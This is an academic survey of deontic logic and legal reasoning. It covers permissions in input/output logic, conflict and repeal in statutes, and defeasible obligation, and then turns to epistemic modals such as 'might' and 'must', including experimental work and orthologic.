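In situation a, x is weakly permitted if (a, ¬x) is not derivable from G. For strong permission, Makinson and van der Torre add a second set of pairs, P, for the permissions that the code explicitly grants. They then distinguish two ways in which further permissions can follow.

A "forward" permission follows when we add a single pair from P to G and treat that pair as an obligation. We may add only one pair at a time, because a code can permit both cycling and not cycling. In Hansen and van der Torre's example, a child has to do homework and may watch television after doing it, so G = {(⊤, h)} and P = {(h, t)}. If the child has done the homework, h is true and watching television is permitted.

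A child who has not done the homework has a forward permission to watch television under out₃, but not under out₁. From (⊤, h) and (h, t), CT gives (⊤, t), and SI then gives (¬h, t). Under out₃, the duty to do homework is therefore enough to produce the permission, whether or not the child fulfils it.

A "backward" permission is one the legislator cannot take away without contradicting permissions that already exist. Formally, (a, x) is a backward permission if adding the prohibition (a, ¬x) to G would make (c, ¬z) derivable for some forward permission (c, z), where c is consistent. Suppose the parents banned television on Sundays. The ban would apply even when the child has done the homework, so it would forbid something they have permitted. Watching television on Sundays is therefore a backward permission, although with out₁ it is not a forward one.

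Makinson and van der Torre explain that citizens need forward permissions to know whether they may do something now, while legislators need backward permissions to know which bans they can add. Raz holds that a permissive statute can rule out future bans, and the definition of backward permission identifies which ones.

The two kinds of permission also extend to different situations. A forward permission to cycle is also a permission to cycle in the rain, while a backward permission to cycle in the rain is also a backward permission to cycle in general. This is because a ban on all cycling would include a ban on cycling in the rain.

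Forward permission gives poor results when a code contradicts itself. Suppose that visitors to a park must keep their dogs on a lead but may also let them off. If we treat the permission as an obligation and add it to G, the output is inconsistent, so visitors are permitted to do anything. Makinson and van der Torre call G and P "cross-coherent" if G does not forbid, under any condition that could arise, something that P permits. If G and P are cross-coherent, which they are not in the park code, every backward permission is also a weak permission.

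Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, in *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, define permission for newer versions of the logic that have a consistency check built into the rules. These versions allow one to join x and y with AND only if they are consistent with each other and with the input. The check is not enough on its own. From conflicting norms (⊤, p) and (⊤, ¬p), one can still argue as follows:

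1. (⊤, p ∨ q), from (⊤, p) by WO
2. (⊤, (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p), from 1 and (⊤, ¬p) by the restricted AND
3. (⊤, q), from 2 by WO

Step 2 passes the check because p can be false while q is true, but q can be anything. Some newer systems therefore drop WO as well. This also blocks Ross's paradox, but it has the unwelcome effect that a norm requiring visitors to keep their dogs on a lead and pick up their litter no longer implies that they must pick up their litter.

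### What a computer can work out

An output is infinite because it contains everything that follows from the heads. Earlier programs could check whether a particular formula was in the output, but this does not help people who do not know which obligations to ask about. Steen proves that for each of the four operations, with or without throughput, the whole output follows from a finite list of formulas, and gives a procedure for finding that list.

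The procedure uses programs that solve the satisfiability problem (SAT): they decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every formula in a set true. With out₁, a norm (a, x) applies to the input A exactly when no assignment makes ¬a and everything in A true. The procedure therefore solves one SAT problem for each norm, and the list consists of the heads of the norms that apply. For out₃, it repeats this until no new norm applies, and the number of SAT problems grows at most with the square of the number of norms. For out₂, out₄ and the search for maximal subsets, the number of SAT problems can grow exponentially.

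Steen wrote a program called *rio* that does this and applied it to a real dispute. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, which had approved the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme. The German court held that the ruling was methodically unsound and outside the European court's powers. Steen's formal version has nine norms, some from each court's point of view. Without a consistency requirement, applying them to the facts produces a contradiction. With the requirement, there are three maximal subsets, one for the European court's position and two for the German court's.

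The sceptical answer is that the German court must follow the ruling if it is methodically sound. Both courts could accept that. When Steen ranks one court's norms above the other's, the program's answer favours that court. The user has to supply the ranking, which is what the courts disagreed about.

Algebra offers a more abstract way to study these logics. In De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues (2025), *Normative implications*, the elements of an algebra stand for propositions, a ≤ b means that a logically implies b, and a ≺ b means that a "normatively implies" b. The relation ≺ obeys counterparts of SI, AND, WO and OR. De Domenico and colleagues define a ⇒ b as the weakest extra condition under which a normatively implies b, so that

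c ≤ a ⇒ b if and only if a ∧ c ≺ b.

For example, citizens may have to pay taxes only if they earn more than a certain amount. Earning that much then logically implies "citizen ⇒ taxes". The condition may also be an infinite disjunction, for example when a car must brake for an obstacle at any speed above zero.

De Domenico and colleagues prove that ≺ and ⇒ carry the same information, because one can define either from the other. Principles about norms therefore become statements about what logically implies what. CT, for instance, becomes

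(⊤ ⇒ b) ∧ (b ⇒ c) ≤ ⊤ ⇒ c.

They also describe a large class of principles that an algorithm can translate in both directions. Unlike pairs, formulas with ⇒ can be nested, as in a ⇒ (b ⇒ c). Norms still have no truth values, since a ⇒ b stands for the circumstances in which a norm holds, and those can obtain or not without any problem.

### Has truth gone, or only moved?

The norms in G have no truth values, but their bodies and heads are ordinary formulas that do, and Cn is ordinary logical consequence. If the input is true and nobody violates a norm, everything in the output of any of the four operations is also true. This is because all the rules are valid when we read each pair (a, x) as the conditional a → x, and these conditionals are all true if nobody violates a norm.

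People have a reason to care about the output because, if the input is true and you fail to bring about something in the output, somebody has violated a norm that is actually in the code. This fact also makes Ross's inference harmless, for the reason Hansen gave for SDL.

But a formula can be true whenever the input is true and nobody violates a norm, and still not be an obligation. If the input is that the cottage has a dog, then "the cottage has a dog" meets this condition, so truth alone can't separate it from a duty to put up a sign. The formulas that meet the condition are exactly the output of the collapsed system, out₄⁺. The four original operations avoid the collapse because they require every output to come from the heads of norms. This requirement does not depend on truth, and it means that norms must be kept separate from formulas.

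Van der Torre and Hansen distinguish two answers to the question of what an output is. In one, a legal adviser uses the code to find out whether the norm-proposition "The owner ought to put up a sign" is true, and it is true because w is in the output. On this reading, input/output logic solves Makinson's problem, since it explains how norms without truth values can make statements about obligations true. It does not show that one norm follows from another.

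A judge, by contrast, takes in facts and issues a norm, as in the old maxim "Give me the facts and I will give you the law". Bulygin wanted a logic that could justify this step. The rules of input/output logic derive new pairs from old ones, but whether a rule is correct depends on whether x is in the output for a, which is a statement about the code and not a norm. The output w means only that there is a sign, and nothing in the formalism makes it an order. Makinson and van der Torre say that the pairs can also represent goals, contingency plans or advice. To treat the output as a norm, the judge has to rely on something outside the logic, such as a legal duty to decide cases according to the code.

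The code also does not determine which operation to use. In textbook logic, truth tables determine whether an inference is valid, but they cannot determine whether a child who skips homework may watch television. The parents would say no, and would therefore have to reject out₃, but the pairs (⊤, h) and (h, t) do not record their reason, which is that television was supposed to be a reward.

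## How does legal reasoning deal with conflict, exception and repeal?

Besides not showing which norms are exceptions to others, a set of pairs does not record who issued each norm or on what date. Lawyers rely on all of this. An invented statute, the Lake Act, is enough to show why:

- Section 1 (2005): Nobody may use a motorboat on the lake.
- Section 2 (2005, repealed in 2020): People who live on the shore may use a motorboat on the lake.
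- Section 3 (2015): Licensed fishers may use a motorboat on the lake.

### Higher, later and more specific norms

Ida is a licensed fisher. Section 1 forbids her to take a motorboat out, and section 3 permits it. Lawyers settle such conflicts with three old rules. Under *lex superior*, a norm from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority, so a statute prevails over a town's bylaw. Under *lex posterior*, a later norm prevails over an earlier one. Under *lex specialis*, a norm for a particular kind of case prevails over a more general one. Sections 1 and 3 have the same rank, but section 3 is later and more specific, so Ida may take a motorboat out.

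The rules for choosing between conflicting norms can give different results. Suppose that in 2022 the town on the lake passes a bylaw banning fishers from using motorboats in July. The bylaw is later and more specific than section 3, but it comes from a lower authority, and lawyers usually put rank first. Or suppose that parliament re-enacts section 1 in 2023. The ban is then later, but the permission is more specific. Lawyers would usually say that the permission survives, though a court might decide that parliament meant to abolish it.

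A norm that gives way to a more specific one stays in force. Section 1 still binds everyone without a licence, and it would bind fishers again if parliament repealed section 3.

### Defaults with priorities

A police officer who sees Ida in a motorboat may conclude that she is breaking the law, then withdraw that conclusion on seeing her licence. Textbook logic does not allow a new fact to overturn a conclusion in this way. The American philosopher John Horty models such reasoning with default rules, which support a conclusion unless something blocks it, and ranks the rules by priority.

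To write the Lake Act as defaults, let m be "she takes a motorboat out", r "she lives on the shore", f "she is a licensed fisher" and u "the trip is unlawful":

- Section 1: from m, conclude u.
- Section 2: from m ∧ r, conclude ¬u.
- Section 3: from m ∧ f, conclude ¬u.

Sections 2 and 3 rank above section 1. The conclusions are norm-propositions about the trip, so a permission can contradict a prohibition without a separate operator for permission.

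A scenario is a set of defaults that a reasoner accepts. Relative to a scenario, a default is triggered if its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the accepted defaults. It is conflicted if those facts and conclusions imply the negation of its own conclusion. It is defeated if a triggered default of higher priority has an incompatible conclusion. Roughly, a scenario is acceptable if it contains exactly those defaults that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

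If the officer knows only m, section 1 is the only triggered default, and u follows. When the officer learns f, section 3 is triggered too and defeats section 1. The acceptable scenario is now the one containing only section 3 instead of the one containing only section 1, so the conclusion changes to ¬u. Without the ranking, both scenarios would be acceptable, and the Act would not settle whether to conclude u or ¬u.

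New norms can change the verdict as well. Otto, in the table, lives on the shore and has no licence.

| Trip | Defaults triggered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ida, 2014 | section 1 | unlawful |
| Ida, 2016 | sections 1 and 3 | lawful |
| Otto, 2019 | sections 1 and 2 | lawful |
| Otto, 2021 | section 1 | unlawful |
| Ida, July 2022 | sections 1 and 3, bylaw | lawful |

The last verdict depends on ranking the bylaw below section 3. If specificity counted for more than rank, the trip would be unlawful. In a further version of Horty's theory, the priorities are themselves conclusions of defaults. "Later norms prevail" and "more specific norms prevail" can then conflict over the re-enacted ban, and another default, which someone has to supply, can rank one above the other.

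### Writing the exception into the rule

The logic that Piazza and Sabatini published in December 2025 also uses defaults, but it expresses exceptions through constraints on each norm rather than a ranking. These constraints must remain consistent with what the reasoner knows or derives. To build a "deontic extension", the reasoner starts from the unconditional duties and applies as many norms as possible without breaking the constraints of any norm already used. Conflicting norms can produce several extensions, and something counts as obligatory if it belongs to at least one.

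One of Piazza and Sabatini's scenarios has two norms about a dog called Fido. The general norm is that you ought not to kill Fido, and the other is that you ought to kill him if he is attacking a child. During an attack the conditions of both norms hold, so there is one extension with a duty to kill the dog and another with a duty not to. Piazza and Sabatini therefore add a constraint to the general norm, that Fido is not attacking a child. A derivation can still apply the general norm during an attack, but it violates the constraint, so it counts only as a "paraproof".

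They prove that an obligation has a genuine proof exactly when it belongs to at least one deontic extension. A version of the cut rule combines a proof of "A or D" with a proof of "not-A or E" to get "D or E". They also prove that whenever the combined derivation respects all the constraints, the same conclusion is provable without this rule.

They also show that adding a norm never removes an obligation, because every old extension is part of some new one. New facts, however, can defeat a conclusion. If parliament only adds section 3 in 2015, it still follows in this logic that Ida must not take a motorboat out. The prohibition disappears only when somebody adds "unless she is a licensed fisher" to section 1.

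### Ideal worlds and normal worlds

Exceptions cause a different problem for the dyadic logics, which rank possible worlds. If the ranking compares every pair of worlds, sections 1 and 3 together imply that Ida ought not to have a licence. Under section 1, nobody uses a motorboat in the best worlds, but under section 3, Ida uses one in at least one of the best worlds where she has a licence. If she had a licence in one of the best worlds overall, then the best worlds where she has a licence would all be among the best overall. She would not use a motorboat in any of them, which contradicts section 3. So she has no licence in any of the best worlds, and in these logics that means she ought not to have one.

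Horty used an example to raise a problem with exceptions to norms. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. On the usual semantics, it follows that you ought not to be served asparagus. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (April 2026), Parent avoids this conclusion by ranking worlds twice, once by how ideal they are and once by how normal they are.

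The ranking by ideality depends on when one obligation overrides another, which requires three things:

1. Nobody can do what both obligations require.
2. The condition of the overriding obligation is more specific.
3. That condition can hold while people comply with the other obligation.

The third requirement excludes contrary-to-duty obligations. "If you kill, kill gently" does not override "Do not kill", because nobody can kill and also comply with the ban.

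An obligation is violated in a world if its condition holds there, what it requires does not, and no obligation that overrides it has a condition that holds there. One world is at least as good as another if every obligation violated in the first is also violated in the second. The normality ranking uses a separate list of rules about what normally happens. The fewer of these rules fail in a world, the more normal it is, and failures of more specific rules count first. O(B/A) is then true if, for some most normal world with A and B, no most normal world with A and ¬B is at least as good.

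In the full asparagus example, you also ought to put your napkin on your lap, and normally you are not served asparagus.

| Possible conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| You ought not to eat with your fingers | yes |
| If served asparagus, you ought not to eat with your fingers | no |
| If served asparagus, you ought to put your napkin on your lap | yes |
| You ought not to be served asparagus | no |

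The last conclusion fails because a world where you eat asparagus with your fingers and have your napkin on your lap contains no violation. The first conclusion depends on the normality ranking. Without that ranking, the same world would show that eating with your fingers can be as good as not doing so, and the general rule against it would no longer hold.

Parent proves that an obligation extends to every more specific condition under which people can still comply, if nothing in the code overrides it. An overridden obligation still holds in its general form, provided the overriding conditions count as abnormal under the code, compliance is possible, and normal worlds include violations.

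The definition of overriding also helps with the cottage example, where splitting the ban on fences and dogs changed the answer in input/output logic. Under this definition, the norm for dog owners overrides a separate ban on fences but not the ban on dogs, so a dog owner ought to have a fence and a sign however one divides up the norms.

Applying this semantics to statutes raises two difficulties. First, only obligations can override, and section 3 is a permission. Parent leaves permissions that act as exceptions to future work. Second, exceptions in law need not be rare. If nearly everyone around the lake had a fishing licence, it would be odd to make section 1's survival depend on a rule that people normally don't have one. One can reply that the rule only describes the background the legislature had in mind, not how common licences are, but then somebody has to decide what that background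 was.

A final result connects the semantics with input/output logic. It assumes that there are no normality rules and that O(x/a) has its older meaning, that x holds in all the best a-worlds. An obligation then follows exactly when it is in the sceptical output of a rewritten code, with throughput and required consistency with the input. The rewriting adds to the body of each norm the negated conditions of all the norms that override it, so "Do not eat with your fingers" becomes "If you are not served asparagus, do not eat with your fingers". For the truth conditions that Parent prefers, the proof shows only that an obligation follows if it is in the output.

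### Alchourrón's objection

Ordinary logic may be enough if one can rewrite the general norm so that it no longer covers the exception. Alchourrón argued in 1993 that "there is no need for a logic of defeasible norms". *Why Was Alchourrón Afraid of Snakes?* (Maranhão 2006) reconstructs his reasons. The snakes are the wavy symbols that logicians use for consequence relations in which new premises can remove conclusions. Alchourrón thought that such relations mix up two steps, changing the premises and then deriving conclusions from them by ordinary logic.

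In his example, killers ought to be punished and minors ought not to be, so the two norms conflict when a ten-year-old kills. Hilpinen thought that both norms could stay as they are, because they don't conflict in normal cases. Alchourrón replied that a judge who acquits the child has changed the first norm to "Killers who are not minors ought to be punished". This change is a decision and should be explicit in the logic.

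The judge cannot decide by choosing the more specific norm, because not all minors are killers and not all killers are minors. In Parent's semantics, neither norm overrides the other, and the child both ought and ought not to be punished. However, the semantics does answer Alchourrón's earlier complaint that Bengt Hansson's dyadic logic does not even imply that adult killers ought to be punished.

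Makinson, who worked with Alchourrón for years, never persuaded him to accept non-monotonic logics. Makinson pointed out that revising premises and then deriving conclusions itself defines a non-monotonic consequence relation. Alchourrón knew this, and had designed a conditional to show that revision and non-monotonic inference give the same results. Maranhão explains that Alchourrón objected on philosophical grounds, because he thought legal scholars should separate describing the law from changing it, and that a default logic hides the boundary between the two. The legal philosopher Aleksander Peczenik objected that revision does not capture how lawyers weigh reasons against each other.

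### Repeal

Repeal is the best case for Alchourrón, whose work with Makinson on the subject grew into the theory of belief change. When parliament repeals section 2, it removes a norm from the Act. One could try to represent this by keeping section 2 and adding a stronger default against it, but the permission would then still exist and could take effect again if something defeated the stronger default. A repealed norm is not merely outweighed. Horty's approach also has to delete section 2 to give the right verdict on Otto's trip in 2021. (The deleted section is still needed in court, since judges normally assess a trip by the law in force when it took place.)

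But rewriting norms makes repeal harder. With both exceptions written in, section 1 becomes "Nobody may use a motorboat on the lake except shore residents and licensed fishers". If one deletes section 2 but keeps this version of section 1, the Act neither permits nor forbids Otto to use a motorboat, though parliament obviously meant the ban to cover him again. To restore the ban, one has to take section 1 as parliament enacted it, delete section 2, and write in the remaining exceptions again. Alchourrón's method therefore works only if one keeps the enacted norms as well as the revised ones. If the norms are treated as defaults instead, the ban applies to Otto as soon as section 2 is deleted.

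Sometimes it is unclear what a repeal removes. Suppose parliament repeals "any rule that forbids electric canoes on the lake", and the Act forbids them only through section 1 combined with a definition that counts them as motorboats. The repeal could then remove section 1, remove the definition, or limit either one. Alchourrón observed that lawyers often make such choices without noticing, and describe the result as a reasonable interpretation.

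### The drowning swimmer

Nora lives elsewhere and has no fishing licence. She takes a motorboat out to save a drowning swimmer. The Lake Act doesn't mention rescues, so section 1 applies to her, but hardly any judge would fine her.

Maranhão discusses a similar case about killing in self-defence. On Alchourrón's view, the judge first adds a norm that rescuers may use motorboats. This norm conflicts with section 1, so the judge then restricts section 1 to trips that are not rescues. On this view the judge has changed the law, even if the change is justified. Dworkin counts unwritten principles as law, so on his view Nora never acted unlawfully. Jorge Rodríguez takes a middle position, in which the judge describes a second system of norms, the one the legislature would have enacted if it had thought of the case.

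Default logic does not settle this dispute, because Horty's approach also gives the verdict "unlawful" until somebody adds a default about rescues and ranks it above section 1. Alchourrón is right that a choice is involved, and his method makes it easy to see. But calling the choice a change in the law has the awkward consequence that Nora broke the law when she set out and the judge excused her by changing it afterwards.

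Alchourrón's method has more trouble with what a court does not know. Suppose the prosecution proves only that somebody took a motorboat out. The revised section 1 applies only to trips that are not rescues and are made by people who are not licensed fishers. By ordinary logic, it does not follow that the section applies until the prosecution has excluded every exception. Alchourrón accepted that nobody can list them all, and quoted Hart's suggestion that every legal rule should end with "unless…". In practice, a court may presume that there was no rescue unless the defence raises the point. Maranhão regards this as applying a norm to a case, which is separate from stating what the norm is. That distinction is fair, but applying norms is a large part of legal reasoning, and it seems to need some logic of defaults to describe presumptions, even if defaults are the wrong way to describe the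 norms themselves.

### Real statutes

Researchers who have tried to formalise real legal texts have not agreed on a formal language. Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, say the field's unsolved problems include how to choose a sufficiently expressive language and how to translate a legal text into it.

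One paper in the volume, by Ha-Thanh Nguyen and colleagues, uses neither modal operators nor separate norms. It starts from the premise that lawyers need a huge amount of time to learn logical notation and write formulas in it. It turns the Vietnamese law on wills into a tree of yes-or-no questions. For example, if the person making the will is not a natural person, there is no right to make one. The order of the questions determines which rule takes priority. Such a tree is easy to read, but it has the same drawback as Alchourrón's revised norms. A tree for the Lake Act would include a question about a fishing licence before the verdict, and after a repeal somebody would have to work out from the original sections which questions to remove.

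In the same volume, Lukas Westhofen and colleagues report on formalising part of the German road traffic act for automated vehicles. A central difficulty, which they call the "congruence problem", is making sure that the formal rules mean the same as the legal ones. Somebody has to decide whether an electric canoe is a motorboat before either a modal operator or a list of explicit norms can represent section 1, so neither solves the problem.

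For conflict and repeal, however, representing norms explicitly has a clear advantage over describing ideal worlds, because rank and date of enactment belong to norms, and parliament repeals norms. The formula O¬m doesn't identify the section that makes it true, so it cannot show what will change when parliament repeals that section. Steen's ranking of the German and European courts' norms likewise depended on keeping the norms separate.

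Statutes also refer to duties, so a list of norms whose conditions mention only facts is not enough. Piazza and Sabatini give the example of a rule that anyone who double-parks, and ought not to, must pay a fine. Its condition includes an obligation as well as a fact. They can express this rule without a modal operator because their proofs distinguish lines about what is the case, what is obligatory and what is permitted. A similar rule in the Lake Act would fine Otto for his motorboat trip in 2021 but not Ida for hers in 2016.

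## Why do "might" and "must" resist classical logic?

When Ann says that her keys might be in the car, she seems to be making a statement rather than giving an order or enacting a rule, and one would expect a statement to obey ordinary logic. Philosophers call "might" and "must" epistemic modals when the words express what some body of knowledge leaves open or settles. They write ◇p for "it might be that p" and □p for "it must be that p", and usually treat □p as equivalent to ¬◇¬p. If the keys must be in the car, it is not the case that they might be somewhere else.

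### Raining, but maybe not

"It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds like a contradiction. So does "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining", a kind of sentence that G. E. Moore made famous. The usual explanation of Moore's sentence is that people who assert something present themselves as knowing it, so someone who asserts the sentence both claims to know that it is raining and denies knowing it. The sentence can easily be true, since it often rains without my knowing.

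Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, showed that this explanation does not work for "might". Supposing something is not asserting it, so Moore's sentence becomes acceptable after "suppose" or "if", but the sentence with "might" is just as bad there.

| Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Suppose it is raining and I don't know it. | Suppose it is raining and it might not be. |
| If it is raining and I don't know it, there is something I don't know. | If it is raining and it might not be, then it is raining. |

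The last sentence should be trivially true, because its second half repeats part of its first half, but people can hardly understand it. Yalcin calls sentences of the form p ∧ ◇¬p or ¬p ∧ ◇p epistemic contradictions. Holliday and Mandelkern (2022) add further cases in *The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals*. "The winner might not be the winner" sounds odd, while "The winner is, for all I know, not the winner" is fine. The oddity also remains if we ask someone to suppose that Sue is the winner and then, in a new sentence, to suppose further that she might not be, so the word "and" does not cause it.

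Belief is a less clear case. *Believing Epistemic Contradictions* describes a burglar, Ari, who believes that a house is empty but also that there is some possibility that someone is inside. Ari seems sensible, although it sounds odd to say that he believes the house is empty and might not be. One explanation is that people can believe something without being certain of it, whereas supposing something means treating it as settled. The sentences with "suppose" and "if" are therefore better evidence.

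If epistemic contradictions really are contradictions, classical logic has an absurd consequence:

1. p and ◇¬p are inconsistent.
2. So ◇¬p entails ¬p, because whatever is inconsistent with p entails ¬p.

If "It is raining and it might not be raining" is a contradiction, classical logic lets us infer from "It might not be raining" that it is not raining. By the same argument, "It might be raining" implies that it is raining. Anyone unsure about the weather could then prove that it is both raining and not raining. That conclusion is unacceptable, so we must either explain why such sentences sound contradictory without treating them as contradictions, or give up part of classical logic.

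### Losing tickets and a missing dog

The distributive law of classical logic also causes trouble. By this law, "p, and either q or r" is equivalent to "either p and q, or p and r". Suppose Ann says, "The keys might be in the car and they might not be, and either they're in the car or they aren't." This is a long-winded way of saying that she doesn't know. But the law makes this equivalent to "Either the keys are in the car and might not be, or they aren't in the car and might be", which is very strange.

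Holliday and Mandelkern use a lottery to show the same thing. The organisers have drawn the winning tickets but not announced them. Each ticket might be a loser. We also know that at least one ticket has won, so ticket 1 is a winner, or ticket 2 is, and so on. By distributivity, either ticket 1 is a winner and might be a loser, or ticket 2 is a winner and might be a loser, and so on. So some winning ticket might be a loser, which does not follow from our ignorance about which tickets won.

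Disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "p or q" and "not q" to "p", has a counterexample too:

1. Either the dog is inside or it must be outside.
2. It is not the case that the dog must be outside.
3. So the dog is inside.

The first premise sounds as trivial as "The dog is inside or outside", and the second is true if we do not know where the dog is. Yet we cannot conclude that the dog is inside.

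### Whose knowledge?

Many philosophers and linguists have tried to give "might" ordinary truth conditions. On the standard view, contextualism, which owes much to Angelika Kratzer, "might p" is true if the body of knowledge or evidence determined by the context leaves p open. Von Fintel and Gillies (2008) describe the canonical account as treating "might" and "must" as quantifiers over possibilities. These possibilities, called accessible worlds, are the ones that the relevant knowledge leaves open.

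This makes p ∧ ◇¬p consistent. If it is raining and Ann has not looked outside, her knowledge leaves open a world where it isn't raining, so both conjuncts are true. Contextualism therefore keeps classical logic, but it gives the sentence roughly the meaning of Moore's sentence, which people can easily suppose.

Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Embedding Epistemic Modals*, defend contextualism by offering a contextualist explanation of Yalcin's examples. Silk, in *How to Embed an Epistemic Modal*, also defends it, but thinks other contextualists have underestimated the objection. A contextualist can say that the relevant information changes after "suppose". If we suppose that it is raining, our information temporarily includes rain, so "it might not be raining" is false. It is hard to explain why this change is compulsory with "might" but does not happen with "for all I know". The information would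 also have to change in a similar way inside each half of the sentence about Ann's keys.

Contextualism faces a different problem when someone knows more than the speaker. *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive* (MacFarlane 2008) gives an example in which you overhear Sally say, "Joe might be in Boston," but you saw Joe in Berkeley an hour ago. MacFarlane expects you to think that Sally has said something false, though you would not think so if she had said, "For all I know, Joe's in Boston." And if George tells Sally that he has just seen Joe in Berkeley, she will naturally reply that she was wrong.

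If only Sally's knowledge matters, her claim was true and she has nothing to take back. If George's knowledge matters too, it is unclear why yours should not. MacFarlane argues that there is no natural place to stop adding people, because someone could listen to a recording of the conversation a year later and react in the same way. But if Sally's claim means that nobody who will ever consider it knows anything that rules out Boston, she was not justified in making it.

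Another option is to count evidence that people could have found. Ian Hacking described the mate of a salvage ship who misreads an old log and says a wreck may be in a certain bay. A more careful look at the log would have shown that the ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Hacking concluded that the mate's claim was false, though nobody knew it at the time. MacFarlane objects that the mate could sensibly say that the wreck may be here or it may be further south, and then suggest checking the log to rule out one of the two places. On Hacking's account, the mate would be admitting that one of these two claims may already be false.

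MacFarlane's own solution is relativism. A sentence is true or false relative to a world w and an information state i, which is a set of worlds. "Might p" is true relative to w and i if p is true at some world in i. Contextualists can agree with this, but they take i from the speaker's situation, while MacFarlane takes it from the situation of whoever assesses the claim. Sally's claim is then true as she assesses it when she makes it, but false as you assess it. Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson independently reached similar conclusions in *Epistemic Modals in Context* (2005).

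| Whose knowledge counts | Is Sally entitled to say it? | Is it true for the eavesdropper? | Should Sally take it back later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally's when she speaks | yes | yes | no |
| That of everyone who ever considers it | no | no | yes |
| The assessor's | yes | no | yes |

Relativism fits MacFarlane's intuitions about Sally best, but it does not solve the problem about "suppose". If it is raining and the assessor doesn't know it, both halves of "It is raining and it might not be" are true relative to that assessor. So relativism, like contextualism, makes epistemic contradictions consistent and needs an extra explanation of why nobody can suppose one.

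### Is Fat Tony dead?

MacFarlane's argument depends on how people judge such cases. Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, tested these judgments in four online experiments. In their main story, a mobster called Fat Tony fakes his own death and watches two experts discuss it on television. Expert A says, "Fat Tony is dead," while the more cautious Expert B says, "Fat Tony might be dead."

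In the first experiment, each of 130 participants rated one of four statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"). The statements were that A's claim was true, that A's claim was false, and the same two about B's claim. All the participants knew that Fat Tony was alive. If people judge "might" claims by their own information, they should judge B's claim as they judge A's. Instead, they were more inclined to agree that B's claim was true than that it was false.

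In the second experiment, Fat Tony himself calls one of the experts' claims true or false, and 123 participants rated their agreement with him. This setup is closer to the cases relativists use, and the results were somewhat closer to what relativism predicts. But participants were still more inclined to call B's claim true.

Next, Knobe and Yalcin asked whether speakers should take claims back. In a longer version of the story, new evidence shows that Fat Tony is alive, and both experts say, "I was wrong." Participants agreed that A was right to say this but gave B a rating near the middle of the scale. The last experiment used MacFarlane's example about Joe. Some participants rated whether it would be appropriate for Sally to take back her claim, and others rated whether her claim was false.

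| Experiment | Participants | Result for "might" | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader judges B's claim | 130 | more agreement with "true" than "false" | below 0.001 |
| Fat Tony judges B's claim | 123 | more agreement with "true" than "false" | 0.01 |
| B says "I was wrong" | 82 | less agreement than for A | below 0.001 |
| Sally's claim about Joe | 159 | more agreement with taking it back than with "false" | below 0.001 |

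(The significance level is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference between the groups.)

When Sally said simply that Joe is in Boston, participants' ratings for taking the claim back and for its being false did not differ significantly, but they did when she said that he might be there. So even if Sally should take back her "might" claim, that is not good evidence that it was false. Knobe and Yalcin suggest that she may be withdrawing its effect on the conversation, which was to keep Boston open as a place where Joe could be. People can also take back orders and questions, which are not false.

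Knobe and Yalcin claim only to have removed one of relativism's main supports, not to have refuted it. Later findings are mixed. *Epistemic Modal Disagreement* (2015) reports two studies in which participants answered direct questions about whether people disagree with each other, and the answers did not fit relativist predictions either. Khoo and Philips (2017) present experiments that they think count against existing versions of both contextualism and relativism. Beddor and Egan, however, found new support for relativism in a feature of truth judgments that earlier studies had overlooked.

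A contextualist who counts only the speaker's knowledge can explain why participants called B's claim true, but still has to explain why they thought Sally should take her claim back. The experiments also don't address the problem of epistemic contradictions, because they deal with "might" claims made on their own.

### A weaker "not"

Holliday and Mandelkern accept that epistemic contradictions are contradictions and change the logic instead. The step they reject is the one from "p and ◇¬p are inconsistent" to "◇¬p entails ¬p". In classical logic, ¬p is the weakest proposition inconsistent with p, which is why every proposition inconsistent with p entails it. Holliday and Mandelkern drop this requirement but keep the following:

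- p ∧ ¬p is never true.
- p ∨ ¬p is always true.
- ¬¬p is equivalent to p.
- If p entails q, then ¬q entails ¬p.

Mathematicians call a negation with these properties an orthocomplement, and they call a structure of propositions with such a negation an ortholattice. Ortholattices that satisfy the distributive law are Boolean algebras, the structures behind classical logic. Holliday and Mandelkern show that an ortholattice is Boolean exactly when ¬p is always the weakest proposition inconsistent with p. So rejecting that step means giving up distributivity as well.

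A coin toss shows how this works. Someone has flipped a coin and nobody has looked at it. There are two worlds, h (heads) and t (tails), and p means "the coin landed heads". Instead of evaluating sentences at worlds, Holliday and Mandelkern evaluate them at "possibilities", which may leave some questions unsettled. In this model, a possibility is a pair (A, I) of sets of worlds, where A is not empty and every world in A is also in I. If q contains no modals:

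- q is true at (A, I) if q holds at every world in A.
- ◇q is true at (A, I) if q holds at one or more worlds in A.
- □q is true at (A, I) if q holds at every world in I.

There are five possibilities:

| Possibility | A | I | What is true there |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | {h} | {h} | p, ◇p, □p |
| x₂ | {h} | {h, t} | p, ◇p |
| x₃ | {h, t} | {h, t} | ◇p, ◇¬p |
| x₄ | {t} | {h, t} | ¬p, ◇¬p |
| x₅ | {t} | {t} | ¬p, ◇¬p, □¬p |

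No row contains both p and ◇¬p, so p ∧ ◇¬p is a contradiction. In classical logic, it would follow that ◇¬p entails ¬p. That entailment fails here, because ◇¬p is true at x₃ and ¬p is not.

The explanation depends on which possibilities are compatible. Two possibilities are compatible if neither makes true anything that the other makes false. In the table, each is compatible with itself and with the rows directly above and below it. A negation ¬q is true at a possibility if q is not true at any possibility compatible with it. At x₃, for example, ¬p is not true, because x₃ is compatible with x₂, where p is true. Yet p is true at x₂ and ◇¬p is true at x₃, and no single possibility makes both true. Holliday and Mandelkern describe such possibilities as compatible but not "compossible". Two complete worlds cannot be related in this way, because each complete world is compatible only with itself.

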